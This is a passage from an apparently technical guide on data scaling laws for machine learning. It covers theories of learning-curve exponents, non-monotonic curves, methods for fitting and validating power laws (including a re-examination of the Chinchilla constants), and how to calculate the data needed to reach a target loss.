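If the dataset is much larger than the number of parameters, the reducible loss falls as 1/D. Bahri and colleagues call this case variance-limited. The training loss is an average over D random samples, so it differs from the loss on unlimited data by a random amount whose variance shrinks as 1/D. This difference shifts the trained parameters slightly. Near the best parameters the loss is almost flat, so a small shift raises it in proportion to the square of the shift, which also shrinks as 1/D. The argument assumes that training and loss are smooth, so that small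 changes in the data cause small changes in the result. Bahri and colleagues do not prove it for training on small random batches, the usual way to train networks.

They tested it on networks with about 1,000 parameters, trained on much larger image datasets. The exponents were close to 1 for every combination of dataset, network design and loss function they tried. A fitted exponent near 1 is therefore a second sign, along with a high floor, that the model may be too small.

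In the resolution-limited case, the model has far more parameters than there are samples. It can fit every training sample exactly, so its validation loss depends on how well it interpolates between them. Suppose the data varies in d independent directions, even if each sample consists of thousands of numbers. Halving the typical distance between neighbouring samples takes twice as many samples on a line, four times as many on a surface and 2^d times as many in d dimensions. The typical distance from a new sample to the nearest of D training samples therefore shrinks as D^(−1/d).

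At the nearest training sample, the model is exactly right. Between there and the new sample, the true function and the model can each change only by a limited amount per unit of distance. The error is therefore at most proportional to the distance, which shrinks as D^(−1/d), so the loss falls at least that fast. Bahri and colleagues expect it to fall faster in typical cases. If the network approximates the function by many small straight pieces, its error grows with the square of the distance. A squared-error loss then grows with the fourth power of the distance, so it falls as D^(−4/d).

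The derivation assumes that the samples lie evenly on a d-dimensional surface, that the target varies smoothly along it, and that the labels contain no noise. These are strong assumptions, but Bahri and colleagues could meet them by generating the data themselves. They labeled points with 2 to 9 input dimensions using a random network, then trained larger networks to imitate it. The measured exponents closely followed 4/d, which is 2 for two dimensions and 0.44 for nine.

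For standard image datasets, they estimated d from the distances between neighbouring images, and found that its relationship to the exponent was "less clear". Other experiments partly support the theory. Adding random noise to the images changed the exponent substantially, while merging the 100 classes of one dataset into fewer, broader ones did not. An exponent measured for one way of labelling a set of images may therefore hold for another, but probably not for noisier images. Wider networks also had higher exponents, up to a certain width, so a team that measures its curve on a narrow network may underestimate how much more data would help a wide one.

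### Clusters in the data

Hutter takes the unequal frequencies as given, and Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, tries to explain where they come from. Brill starts with a high-dimensional grid of all possible inputs and links two neighbouring inputs if the same rule gives the right answer for both. Brill assumes that each link is present at random with probability p. Percolation theory, the mathematics of random connections, then describes the clusters of linked inputs that form.

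When p is low, there are many small clusters that a model has to learn separately, but when p is high, one giant cluster dominates and the task is to fit one function, as in the resolution-limited case. At the threshold, clusters of all sizes exist, and the number of clusters with s inputs falls as s^(−5/2) if the grid has at least six dimensions. Brill derives from this that the k-th largest cluster has size proportional to k^(−2). That is Hutter's case with α = 1, so the exponent on data is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5.

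A model can also make errors within clusters that appear in its training data. Clusters at the threshold have an effective dimension of 4, and these errors shrink as D^(−c/4), where c is 2 for a model that predicts a constant value in each small region and 4 for a piecewise linear model. The total loss is the sum of this term and the loss from unseen clusters, and the term with the smaller exponent dominates on large datasets. For a typical neural network, c is 4, so the loss from unseen clusters dominates and the exponent is 0.5.

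Ranking the clusters is the weak step in this derivation. Brill ranks them by the chance that a random input falls into a cluster of at least a given size, which favours large clusters. Counting the clusters themselves would give sizes proportional to k^(−2/3), and Hutter's formula would no longer apply. Brill tested the theory on 50 sets of simulated clusters, and the losses closely matched the predictions. But the simulation grew each cluster outward from a random starting point, which favours large clusters in the same way, so the test could not have revealed this problem.

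Even in this theory, a fitted exponent can differ from the true one. Brill's test model has c = 2, so both terms have an exponent of 0.5, and the loss gains a logarithmic factor, making it proportional to (1 + 0.5·ln D)·D^(−0.5). A power law fitted near 10,000 samples would therefore have an exponent of only about 0.41.

### Predicted and measured exponents

Exponent 1 for small models and 4/d for artificial data are real predictions, since Bahri and colleagues derived them without fitting them to the results. For large networks on natural data, the theories mostly accommodate whatever exponent an experiment finds. The table takes exponents from earlier sections and works out which α Hutter's formula would need, and which d would make 4/d match:

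| Task | Measured exponent | α needed | d needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting words (Hestness and colleagues) | 0.066 | 0.07 | 61 |
| Links in a graph (Bechler-Speicher and colleagues) | 0.188 | 0.23 | 21 |
| Code (Luo and colleagues) | 0.298 | 0.42 | 13 |
| Classifying images (Hestness and colleagues) | 0.35 | 0.54 | 11 |
| Predicting text (Qin and colleagues) | 0.435 | 0.77 | 9 |

Both theories can match any exponent between 0 and 1, one by choosing α and the other by choosing d, so a match alone is no evidence for either. The two text experiments would imply d = 61 and d = 9 for broadly similar data. Independent measurements of α and d don't settle the matter either. Word frequencies in ordinary text have α close to 0, which would mean that a language model hardly improves with more text. The relevant features are presumably not single words, but nobody has a list of them with their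 frequencies.

Brill's predicted exponent of 0.5 is higher than the values measured for language models, which are 0.28 in the original Chinchilla fit and 0.37 in a later reanalysis. Brill concludes that language models could still learn more efficiently from data. On this reading, a lower measured exponent does not count against the theory, which makes it hard to refute. The theory also has a free parameter, p. Brill argues that useful datasets lie near the threshold because data far below it has little structure to learn and data far above it is too hard to learn, but did not measure p for any real dataset.

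The frequencies may not set the exponent for language. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, generated artificial data from layered rules, much as a grammar builds sentences from phrases and phrases from words. When the task was to classify whole sequences, Hutter's exponent appeared only after a long early phase, and in one set-up this took far more than 10,000 samples. Fitting a power law to smaller datasets in such a case would give the wrong slope. When the task was to predict the next symbol, the layered structure determined the exponent, and the rule frequencies changed only the details of the curve.

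*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós et al., 2026) comes closest to a prediction for real text. Its theory assumes that a model with more data can use words from further back. The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance between them, as distance^(−b), and the uncertainty about the next token shrinks with the length of the preceding text, as length^(−g). With D tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is about 1/√D, so the model can detect a correlation only up to the distance where distance^(−b) equals D^(−1/2), which grows as D^(1/(2b)). The reducible loss falls as this distance to the power −g, and therefore as D^(−g/(2b)).

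For TinyStories, they measured g = 0.325 and b = 0.88, which predicts an exponent of 0.185. For Wikipedia articles, the values 0.265 and 0.94 predict 0.141. When language models were trained from scratch on increasing amounts of each text, their loss followed these slopes within the margin of error over most of the range tested. According to this theory, ten times as much text would cut the loss by 35 percent for the stories and by 28 percent for Wikipedia. Their plots show the total loss without subtracting a floor, so these exponents are comparable to Kaplan and colleagues' 0.095 but not to the 0.435 in the table.

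A team still cannot make this forecast before training a model. Cagnetta and colleagues cannot measure g by counting, because almost every long passage of text occurs only once, so they estimate it from the losses of a model already trained on the largest dataset available. They tested the theory only where the model uses a few tens of preceding tokens, and they do not know whether it holds for commercial models with trillions of training tokens. No equivalent calculation exists for images, sensor data or robot demonstrations. A team therefore has to measure its own exponent, and can use the theories to judge whether the result is plausible.

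### When more data makes the error worse

All of these theories describe curves that only fall. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (Loog and Viering, 2022) collects cases in which the error rises with more data, even when averaged over many training sets.

The best-known exception to a steadily falling loss is a temporary peak, called peaking or sample-wise double descent, which typically occurs when the number of samples is close to the number of parameters. Consider a linear model with 100 inputs and noisy targets. With exactly 100 samples, only one setting of the parameters fits all of them, and it often needs extreme values to fit the noise. With fewer samples, many settings fit, and the training method can choose a moderate one. With more samples, the noise averages out. For random inputs and equal amounts of signal and noise, the standard formulas give an expected squared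 error above the floor of about 1.5 at 50 samples, 10.1 at 90, 11.1 at 110 and 1.0 at 200. A team with runs at 50 and 90 samples would conclude that more data increases the error, while a team with runs at 110 and 200 would expect far too much improvement from the next doubling. A carefully tuned penalty on large parameters (regularisation) can remove the peak.

In other cases the error rises and never recovers, which Loog and Viering call dipping. This requires that the model cannot represent the true relationship and that training minimises a different measure from the one used for evaluation. An example is a classifier trained on squared error but judged by its error rate. A team that plots the same loss it trains on avoids this problem, but may see it when plotting accuracy. Loog and Viering also count transfer between tasks as a possible case, since adding data from a different source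 can make a model worse on the target task.

Validation loss can rise with more data even when training and evaluation use the same loss function. Loog and Viering describe a learner that estimates how often a fair coin lands heads. It initially treats every possible bias as equally likely, so it predicts heads with probability 0.5, which happens to be correct, and its expected cross-entropy is 0.693. After one flip its prediction moves to 2/3 or 1/3, and the expected loss rises to 0.752. After two flips the expected loss is 0.765, and it then falls back towards 0.693. More generally, a learner that starts close to the right answer can get worse with a little more data before it improves.

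In 2022, Loog and Viering could not say how common such curves are in practice. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) measured learning curves for 28 learning methods on 265 classification datasets, with eight dataset sizes per doubling. About 14 percent of the curves were significantly ill-behaved, meaning the error rose somewhere or the benefit of extra data grew instead of shrinking. The share was 1.9 percent for gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees, 27.9 percent for simple neural networks and 37.7 percent for linear discriminant analysis, a classical statistical method. Rescaling the inputs rarely helped. The datasets are mostly small tables, so these rates do not carry over to large networks trained on text or images.

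Yan and colleagues also found that the usual curve formulas fit the ill-behaved curves clearly worse than the well-behaved ones. A power law can only fall, so it cannot represent a peak. If repeated runs confirm that the loss rises between two sizes, the team should first tune the regularisation and then fit the curve only to sizes beyond the peak.

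## Fitting the curve and checking the fit

Once a team has one validation loss for each dataset size, it can choose a formula, fit its constants to the points, and check the curve against sizes left out of the fit. The check is the most important step because several formulas usually fit the same few points closely but give very different losses at larger sizes.

### Candidate curves

Five formulas cover most cases:

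| Curve | Formula | Constants | Effect of doubling D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law without a floor | L = B·D^(−β) | 2 | multiplies the whole loss by 2^(−β) |
| Power law with a floor | L = E + B·D^(−β) | 3 | multiplies the reducible loss by 2^(−β) |
| Log-linear | L = a − b·ln D | 2 | subtracts b·ln 2 |
| Exponential with a floor | L = E + A·e^(−kD) | 3 | squares the fraction (L − E)/A |
| Broken power law | L = E + B·D^(−β₁)·[1 + (D/D_b)^(1/f)]^(−f·(β₂ − β₁)) | 6 | multiplies the reducible loss by 2^(−β₁) well below D_b and by 2^(−β₂) well above it |

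The broken power law has one exponent for small datasets and another for large ones. D_b is the dataset size at which the slope changes, and f sets how gradual the change is. This form suits curves like Hutter's word example, which follow one slope for a while and then fall faster. But fitting its six constants takes at least seven dataset sizes, with several on each side of the break, and few teams have that many.

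The log-linear curve falls without limit. It reaches zero at D = e^(a/b) and then goes negative, which cross-entropy and squared error cannot do. Viering and Loog therefore distrust it even where it fits well, because its prediction error must eventually exceed any bound. It can still describe a short stretch of a learning curve.

Past comparisons don't settle which formula to use. In one study covered by Viering and Loog's survey, a researcher trained decision trees on 121 datasets, and at least one simple formula fitted well in 86 cases. The exponential with a floor had the smallest error in 64 of them and the power law with a floor in 13. However, the study scored each formula only on the points used to fit it, so its results are a poor guide to how well the formulas predict performance on larger datasets. The power law with a floor is a sensible default for validation loss, for the theoretical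 reasons given earlier. Fitting the other formulas too shows how much the estimate depends on that choice.

### Steps of the fit

An optimiser fits the curve by adjusting its constants step by step to reduce a measure of the curve's error. Bryant and Liu start from the residual on the log of the loss, r = ln L̂ − ln L, where L is the measured loss and L̂ is the curve's value at the same dataset size. A residual of 0.01 means the curve is about 1 percent too high. A 1 percent error therefore counts the same at a loss of 2.0 as at a loss of 1.4.

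Many researchers instead take logarithms of both sides of the power law and fit a straight line. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws and found this very common. They advise against it because the transformation exaggerates errors at small values. The problem is worst when the researcher subtracts a floor first. Suppose the floor E is 1, and two losses with true values of 2.000 and 1.435 are both measured 0.02 too high. The error in ln L is 0.010 for the larger loss and 0.014 for the smaller one, but the error in ln(L − E) is 0.020 and 0.045. The point nearest the floor then distorts the line most, although its measurement is no worse.

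In a least-squares fit, a single bad run can pull the curve away from all the others. The Huber loss limits this by counting a residual r as r²/2 up to a threshold τ and as τ·(|r| − τ/2) beyond it. With Bryant and Liu's threshold of 0.05, a run with a residual of 0.2 adds 0.00875 to the total instead of 0.02. When there are only five points, though, the team has to repeat any run that looks odd, because no loss function can distinguish an accident from the start of a bend in the curve.

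The optimiser can also get stuck at constants that no small change improves, even though very different constants would fit better. The usual remedy is to start it from many random points and keep the best result. Bryant and Liu used 30 starts for most formulas and 200 for one with nine constants. Hoffmann and colleagues used a grid of 4,500 starts for the original Chinchilla law. Li and colleagues got different laws by changing only the starting points when they fitted the Chinchilla formula to their own language models, which had 12 million to 1 billion parameters.

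It also helps to divide D by a typical dataset size before fitting. If D is in the billions, keeping the curve in place after a tiny change in β takes a large change in B, which makes it hard for the optimiser to adjust both at once.

There is a simpler method for a learning curve with D as its only variable. With β fixed, E + B·D^(−β) is linear in E and B, so ordinary regression of L on D^(−β) finds the best E and B exactly. The team can repeat this for β = 0.01, 0.02 and so on, and plot the remaining error against β. The data determine the exponent if the plot has a sharp minimum rather than a long flat valley. This method minimises squared errors in the loss itself, which makes little difference when the losses differ by less than a factor of two.

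The last step is to put an interval around each constant. Bryant and Liu use the bootstrap: they draw as many runs as they originally had, at random with replacement, refit the curve, and repeat this 200 times. The interval for each constant covers the middle 95 percent of its fitted values. This works with hundreds of runs but badly with five, because about one resample in ten would contain at most two different dataset sizes, too few to determine three constants. With so few sizes, a team can instead add random noise to each measured loss, as large as the spread between seeds, and refit after each draw.

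### Five points and three wrong curves

An invented example shows how little a good fit proves. The true curve is L = 1 + D^(−0.3), with D in millions of samples, and there is no noise at all. The table gives the loss at five sizes and the amount by which it lies above (+) or below (−) the best-fitting version of three wrong curves:

| D (millions) | Loss | Power law without a floor | Log-linear | Exponential with a floor |
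|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.000 | +0.021 | +0.030 | +0.016 |
| 2 | 1.812 | −0.010 | −0.017 | −0.028 |
| 4 | 1.660 | −0.017 | −0.029 | +0.002 |
| 8 | 1.536 | −0.008 | −0.012 | +0.027 |
| 16 | 1.435 | +0.015 | +0.028 | −0.018 |
| R² | | 0.995 | 0.985 | 0.989 |

R² is the share of the variation in the losses that the curve accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit. All three curves have an R² of at least 0.985. The fitted formulas are L = 1.98·D^(−0.12), L = 1.97 − 0.203·ln D and L = 1.449 + 0.731·e^(−0.313D). The exponent in the first formula is far too low, 0.12 instead of 0.3, as expected of a fit that ignores the floor.

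The residuals show systematic errors in a fit that R² can miss. For the power law without a floor and for the log-linear curve, the measured losses lie above the curve at both ends and below it in the middle. Random errors would change sign without any pattern, so this pattern means that the real curve bends more than the fitted one. The exponential bends too much and flattens too early. Its floor of 1.449 is higher than the loss the model has already reached at 16 million samples.

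The curves diverge quickly outside the measured range. At 128 million samples, the true loss is 1.233. The power law without a floor gives 1.108, the log-linear curve gives 0.986, which is below the true floor, and the exponential gives 1.449. For a target loss of 1.2, the power law without a floor and the log-linear curve would both estimate less than a third of the data actually needed.

The pattern is easy to miss in real runs because the residuals of the power law without a floor are at most 0.021, less than the typical spread of 0.027 between the repeated language-model runs mentioned earlier. Detecting an arch this small requires averaging several seeds per dataset size.

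### Why the floor and the exponent trade off

Even the correct formula can be hard to pin down. Here are the same five points again, this time with a power law whose floor is set by hand and whose B and β come from the best straight line through ln(L − E):

| Assumed floor E | Fitted exponent β | Largest miss on the five points | Loss at 160 million samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.021 | 1.08 |
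| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.016 | 1.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.23 | 0.009 | 1.17 |
| 1.0 (true) | 0.30 | 0.000 | 1.22 |
| 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.022 | 1.29 |

Every row would pass as a good fit if the runs had noise of 0.02, because the curves have about the same slope in the middle of the range. When ln D increases by a small amount, the loss falls by β·(L − E) times that amount. A higher floor makes L − E smaller, but a larger β makes up for it, so at 4 million samples the product is about 0.20 in every row.

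The rows can be told apart only by how much their curves bend. On a plot of loss against ln D, the slope changes at a rate of β²·(L − E), which is β times the steepness of the curve. Curves with the same slope but different exponents therefore bend by different amounts, and the gap between them grows roughly with the square of the range in ln D. Sizes that span a factor of 4 instead of 16 would shrink the gap about fourfold, to well below the noise, while sizes that span a factor of 256 would make it about four times as large. Adding sizes inside the same range helps much less than extending the range.

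Three dataset sizes in equal ratios are enough to show how sensitive the floor is, since they determine the constants without an optimiser. For losses L₁, L₄ and L₁₆ at 1, 4 and 16 million, let q = (L₄ − L₁₆)/(L₁ − L₄). Then q = 4^(−β), and the floor is E = L₁ − (L₁ − L₄)/(1 − q). The exact losses give β = 0.30 and E = 1.00. An error of 0.02 in the loss at 16 million would change these to β = 0.37 and E = 1.15 if the loss were too high, or to β = 0.24 and E = 0.79 if it were too low.

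Large experiments have the same problem. Bryant and Liu fitted their eight-constant formula to 238 published language-model runs, with datasets from 5 million to 29 billion tokens. The 95 percent interval for the floor ran from 0 to 2.17, and for the 245 Chinchilla results it ran from 0.42 to 1.88. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) calls this the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's term for many different models fitting the same data about equally well. A team in this position should repeat its calculations with several pairs of floor and exponent that fit about equally well, instead of using only the best one.

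### Two published fits that rest on little

Collisions in a particle collider produce jets, which are narrow sprays of particles. Amram, Faroughy and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation*, turned recorded jets into sequences of tokens and trained a transformer to predict the next token. They used eight dataset sizes from 6.4 million to 8.1 billion tokens and fitted a power law with a floor. The fit gave β = 0.74, with a 95 percent interval of 0.58 to 0.79, and a floor of 7.195 nats.

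Nearly all of this depends on the smallest dataset. The loss fell by about 0.38 nats over the full range of sizes but by only about 0.04 over the seven larger ones, and at two of those it varied between seeds by almost that much. The smallest run was also unlike the others. It reached its best loss after 6 of 196 planned passes through the data and then got worse, whereas the model trained on 35 million tokens kept improving until pass 141 of 147. With the published constants, the curve at 35 million tokens is about 0.11 above the floor. The measured losses from that size upward span less than 0.11, so the curve appears to miss that point as well.

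When the floor was left free, the optimiser placed it above the loss of the largest run, so Amram and colleagues fixed it at the lowest loss they had measured. This value agrees with the 7.193 they found by varying model size, but only because the largest runs were already close to saturation. They describe the dataset-size result as much less conclusive than the one for model size. Their practical finding, that more jets barely improve this model beyond 35 million tokens, holds whatever β is.

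The evidence is thinner still for satellite images. In *Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models*, Wickrema, Mace and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.8 billion parameters to fill in hidden parts of images, using six dataset sizes between 5,000 and 1 million full scenes. In about half of the runs, the loss got stuck at a high plateau early in training. A line through all six points on a log-log plot had an R² of 0.18. After they removed the three stuck runs, a line through the remaining three points had an R² of 0.941 and an exponent of 0.03, so each doubling of the dataset would lower the loss by about 2 percent.

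It is reasonable to leave out a run that failed for technical reasons, and Wickrema and colleagues disclose that they did so. But three points are very few for fitting a line with two constants. If the three losses were random numbers unrelated to dataset size, R² would still reach 0.94 about one time in six. Repeating the stuck runs with new seeds would test the fit properly, and they planned to do that.

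Their exponent also comes from a different formula than the one they recommend for planning. The recommended formula, A + B·N^(−a), where N is the number of images, has a floor A, but they estimated a by regressing the log of the total loss on the log of N, which assumes that the floor is zero. In the invented example above, this shortcut turned an exponent of 0.30 into 0.12. An exponent of 0.03 may therefore mean that more images hardly help, or that most of the loss is floor.

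### The extrapolation test

A team wants to know the loss at a dataset size it does not have yet, so it should test the curve on exactly that kind of prediction. In an extrapolation test, the team leaves out the largest dataset size, fits each candidate curve to the smaller ones, and compares the predictions with the loss it measured at the size it left out. The invented example gives these results when the curves see only the sizes up to 8 million:

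| Curve | Predicted loss at 16 million | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Power law with a floor | 1.435 | 0.000 |
| Power law without a floor | 1.401 | −0.034 |
| Log-linear | 1.366 | −0.070 |
| Exponential with a floor | 1.520 | +0.085 |
| No change from 8 million | 1.536 | +0.101 |

The correct formula has the smallest error here because the points contain no noise. With noisy points, a three-constant curve fitted to four dataset sizes can have a larger error than a simpler curve, for the reasons given above.

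The test often distinguishes formulas that R² cannot. *Skaling* (2026) introduces a formula for language-model loss and compares it with the Chinchilla formula on a large published set of runs. The two have nearly the same R², 0.998 for the new formula and 0.995 for Chinchilla. But when they predict losses for datasets larger than any in the fit, the Chinchilla formula's error is more than twice as large, 1.98 against 0.88.

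The last row of the table, which assumes that nothing changes, is a baseline every curve should beat, but fitted formulas don't always beat it. *In Search of Best Learning Curve Model* (Nguyen, 2022), a bachelor's thesis, tested 15 formulas and this baseline on curves from 20 learning methods and 246 classification datasets. The curves measured accuracy, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The baseline had the lowest average error, 0.204, compared with 0.244 for the best formulas. A power law with four constants came first in a comparison of ranks, which limits the influence of a few very bad fits. The baseline came first again when the fits could use 80 percent of the data, probably because many of the curves had levelled off by then.

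A fitted curve is usually better than no curve, but occasional large errors worsen its average performance. Nguyen's datasets are mostly small, and many of the learning methods stop improving early. The baseline should do worse for a large neural network that is still data-limited, and a team can check this using runs it already has.

Bryant and Liu ran the test on nine collections of runs, four of their own and five from published language-model studies. They held out the runs with the largest datasets, fitted six formulas to the rest, and scored each by the root-mean-square error of ln L. A score of 0.05 means a typical error of about 5 percent in L.

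| Held-out runs | Bryant and Liu's formula | Chinchilla formula | Best of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.137 | 0.124 | 0.156 |
| CIFAR-100 (photos) | 0.078 | 0.179 | 0.121 |
| Darcy flow (simulated flow through porous ground) | 0.171 | 0.385 | 0.209 |
| TinyStories (simple stories) | 0.056 | 0.063 | 0.062 |
| Chinchilla | 0.008 | 0.027 | 0.013 |
| Muennighoff (repeated text) | 0.046 | 0.109 | 0.069 |
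| Gadre (small models, much text) | 0.014 | 0.037 | 0.024 |
| Porian | 0.033 | 0.114 | 0.081 |
| Farseer | 0.007 | 0.015 | 0.007 |

Their formula has the lowest error on seven of the nine. On the Farseer runs, its error matches that of the formula designed for those runs to three decimals. On MNIST, the Chinchilla formula has a lower error, even though their formula fits the complete set of MNIST runs much more closely, with an error of 0.130 against 0.230. A closer fit to the available points did not give a better prediction for the largest dataset. When they held out the most expensive runs instead of the largest datasets, their formula also did worse on TinyStories, with an error of 0.183 against 0.079 for the best rival. The Gadre scores come from only four held-out runs, so small differences there mean little.

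Whether a forecast error is small enough depends on how much doubling the data lowers the loss. For the photo model described earlier, doubling the unique photos cut the loss by more than a quarter, so a forecast that is typically off by 8 percent is still usable. For the story model, doubling the unique text cut the loss by about 5 percent, so the typical error of 5.6 percent is about as large as the gain from a doubling. The held-out datasets were also only two to five times as large as the next smaller ones in Bryant and Liu's own experiments, so a low error there is weak evidence about a dataset 50 times as large.

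A broken power law with two breaks, one of the rival formulas, never ranked first. That is only weak evidence about how useful it would be for a plain learning curve, because Bryant and Liu gave it a single variable, while the runs also differed in model size and training length.

They also caution that bootstrap intervals are too narrow for forecasts, because the bootstrap measures only how much the fitted curve moves when the runs change. It leaves out the noise in a new run and any error from using the wrong formula. They therefore build the interval from repeated extrapolation tests, a method called conformal prediction. They sort the runs by size, fit the smallest 40 percent, predict the rest and record the errors in ln L. They repeat this, raising the cut by 5 percentage points each time, until it passes 85 percent. The range that holds the middle 90 percent of all the errors becomes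 the interval around a new prediction.

A team with six dataset sizes can do a rough version of this by fitting the curve to the four smallest sizes and predicting the loss at the fifth and sixth, then fitting it to the five smallest and predicting the loss at the sixth. Three errors are too few for a 90 percent interval, but if one of them is 4 percent, the team has no reason to trust a forecast to within 1 percent.

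### The Chinchilla constants

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind used three methods to estimate how to divide a computing budget between model size and data. The third was a direct fit of the Chinchilla formula. The resulting constants are the best known in the field but failed a later check, after other researchers had used them widely.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, repeated the third method using losses reconstructed from the published plots, because they had no access to the originals. The published constants fitted these points badly and disagreed with the other two methods. The published confidence intervals were also implausibly narrow. They would have needed more than 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500. Since an interval normally shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, theirs were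 at least 30 times too narrow.

Besiroglu and colleagues found two causes. First, the optimiser stopped too early because the misfit was poorly scaled. Such programs stop when another step brings almost no improvement, so if all the numbers are tiny, they can stop while the fit is still improving. Second, the paper printed rounded constants, and rounding the exponent matters at this scale. At 10 billion tokens, changing β by 0.005 while keeping B the same changes the data term by about 12 percent.

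The new fit by Besiroglu and colleagues agrees with the other two methods. Its exponent on data is 0.37 instead of 0.28, so each doubling of the text removes about 23 percent of the data term instead of 18. The Shape of Code blog post *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reports errors in how Besiroglu and colleagues extracted the points from the plot.

Hoffmann and colleagues' recommended balance between model size and data has held up better than their fitted constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) varied the original procedure in several ways and still confirmed the balance. The balance is the point where the model-size and data terms matter equally, so it moves little when both terms change together. A forecast of the loss at a larger D depends on E, B and β separately, so it can change even when the balance doesn't. Anyone who uses constants from a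 published law to estimate data needs should first check that the constants reproduce the losses of a few of their own runs.

### What to record

Few papers give enough detail for such a check. Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 45 reported a fitted law, but only 28 described the curve fitting and 17 provided the measured scores or the trained models. Most did not validate the law in any meaningful way. Li and colleagues propose a checklist with four parts, which a team can also use for its own notes:

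- The formula: its constants, the quantities it relates, and the assumptions behind it.
- The training runs: how many models, at which sizes, on what data and with how many repeats, how the team counted parameters and samples, and how it chose the learning rate and other settings at each size.
- The measurements: which checkpoints the team scored, on which validation samples, and whether it averaged or interpolated the results.
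- The fit: the measure of misfit, the optimiser and its starting points, any runs left out, and the test of the result.

To see which of these choices matter, they refitted the Chinchilla formula to three collections of language-model runs, changing one choice at a time. The recommended amount of data per parameter shifted a great deal when they left out all models above about 100 million parameters, and also when they used one learning rate for all model sizes instead of tuning it for each. Changing the measure of misfit mattered less, although it still produced a wide range of recommendations. Their experiments concern the balance between data and model size, not the loss at a given D, so the effects on a plain learning curve may be smaller or larger.

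Li and colleagues add that no known procedure guarantees a good fit. The raw losses are therefore the most useful thing to keep, since anyone can fit another formula to them later.

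## Calculating how much more data a target loss needs

A fitted curve gives a loss for each dataset size. To estimate how much data a target loss L* needs, a team solves the curve's formula for D*, the dataset size at which the curve reaches L*. A small error in the curve can become a large error in D*, especially when L* is close to the floor.

### Solving each formula for the dataset size

For the power law with a floor, the calculation has three steps:

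1. Subtract the floor from the target. The result, L* − E, is the reducible loss the model may still have.
2. Divide B by this number.
3. Raise the result to the power 1/β.

This gives D* = (B/(L* − E))^(1/β). In the invented example from the previous section, the true curve is L = 1 + D^(−0.3), with D in millions of samples. For a target of 1.2, the allowed reducible loss is 0.2 and B/0.2 is 5, so reaching the target takes 5^(1/0.3), or about 214 million samples. The largest dataset has 16 million, so the team would have to collect about 198 million more.

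It is often easier to calculate how much the dataset has to grow. If the team has D_now samples and the curve gives a loss of L_now at that size, B cancels out:

| Curve | Data requirement D* | Growth from the current dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Power law with a floor | (B/(L* − E))^(1/β) | multiply by ((L_now − E)/(L* − E))^(1/β) |
| Power law without a floor | (B/L*)^(1/β) | multiply by (L_now/L*)^(1/β) |
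| Log-linear | e^((a − L*)/b) | multiply by e^((L_now − L*)/b) |
| Exponential with a floor | ln(A/(L* − E))/k | add ln((L_now − E)/(L* − E))/k |

L_now should be the curve's value at the current size, because noise in a single measured loss would affect the answer. The broken power law has no direct formula for D*, but since its loss only falls as the dataset grows, a computer can find D* by trying sizes and narrowing the interval that contains it.

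Under the exponential curve, cutting the reducible loss by a given factor takes a fixed number of additional samples, while the other curves in the table require multiplying the dataset. With the fitted rate from the example, k = 0.313 per million samples, halving the reducible loss takes 2.2 million more samples, cutting it to a tenth takes 7.4 million, and cutting it to a hundredth takes 14.7 million. A team that wrongly assumes an exponential will therefore expect to need very little additional data for any target above the fitted floor.

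### What a lower loss costs without a floor

For a power law without a floor, reducing the loss from L_now to L* takes r^(−1/β) times as much data, where r = L*/L_now. Novikov describes the practical problem as finding how many times more data is needed to cut the error by a given amount, such as half. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/β) times as much data.

The next table shows this calculation for exponents from earlier sections and for the median exponent of 0.495 that *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (2026) reports for methods such as random forests and linear regression.

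| Exponent β | Task | Data factor for a 10% lower loss | Data factor for half the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | Satellite images | 33.5 | 11 billion |
| 0.066 | Predicting words | 4.9 | 36,000 |
| 0.095 | Predicting web text | 3.0 | 1,500 |
| 0.3 | Speech recognition | 1.4 | 10 |
| 0.495 | Tabular data | 1.2 | 4.1 |

The first four exponents describe the total loss. The last comes from curves with a floor, so its factors apply only to the loss above the floor.

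When the exponent is small, even a modest reduction in loss can require an impossible amount of data. Wickrema and colleagues trained on up to a million satellite scenes, which cover 415 million square kilometres, counting repeated views. With their exponent of 0.03, lowering the loss by 10 percent would take about 14 billion square kilometres, or 27 times the surface area of the Earth.

Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019), in *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, used this kind of calculation to plan computer hardware. They asked experts for desirable error levels in five fields, consulted earlier estimates of the lowest possible error, and solved floorless power laws for the data needed:

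| Field | Current error | Target | β | Published data factor | r^(−1/β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting words | 3.37 nats | 2.48 nats | 0.066 | 100 | 104 |
| Predicting characters | 1.30 bits | 0.70 bits | 0.092 | 971 | 836 |
| Translation | 28% | 12% | 0.128 | 750 | 750 |
| Speech recognition | 9.5% | 4% | 0.291 | 33 | 20 |
| Image classification | 19.4% | 5% | 0.309 | 81 | 80 |

The last column repeats the calculation with the printed exponents, and three rows agree. For characters, an exponent of 0.090 instead of 0.092 would explain the gap, which shows how much a rounded exponent can matter. For speech, the exponent would have to be about 0.25, so rounding can't explain that gap.

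A larger problem is that the two language targets were close to estimates of the entropy of English, the loss that even a perfect model would have, and a curve without a floor is least reliable near that limit. If the real floor for words were 2.0 nats and the curve had the same steepness at the current loss of 3.37, the exponent on the reducible loss would be 0.066 × 3.37/1.37, or about 0.162. Reaching 2.48 would then take (1.37/0.48)^(1/0.162), or about 640 times as much data instead of 100. With a floor of 2.48 or higher, no amount of data would be enough.

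### Different answers from the same five points

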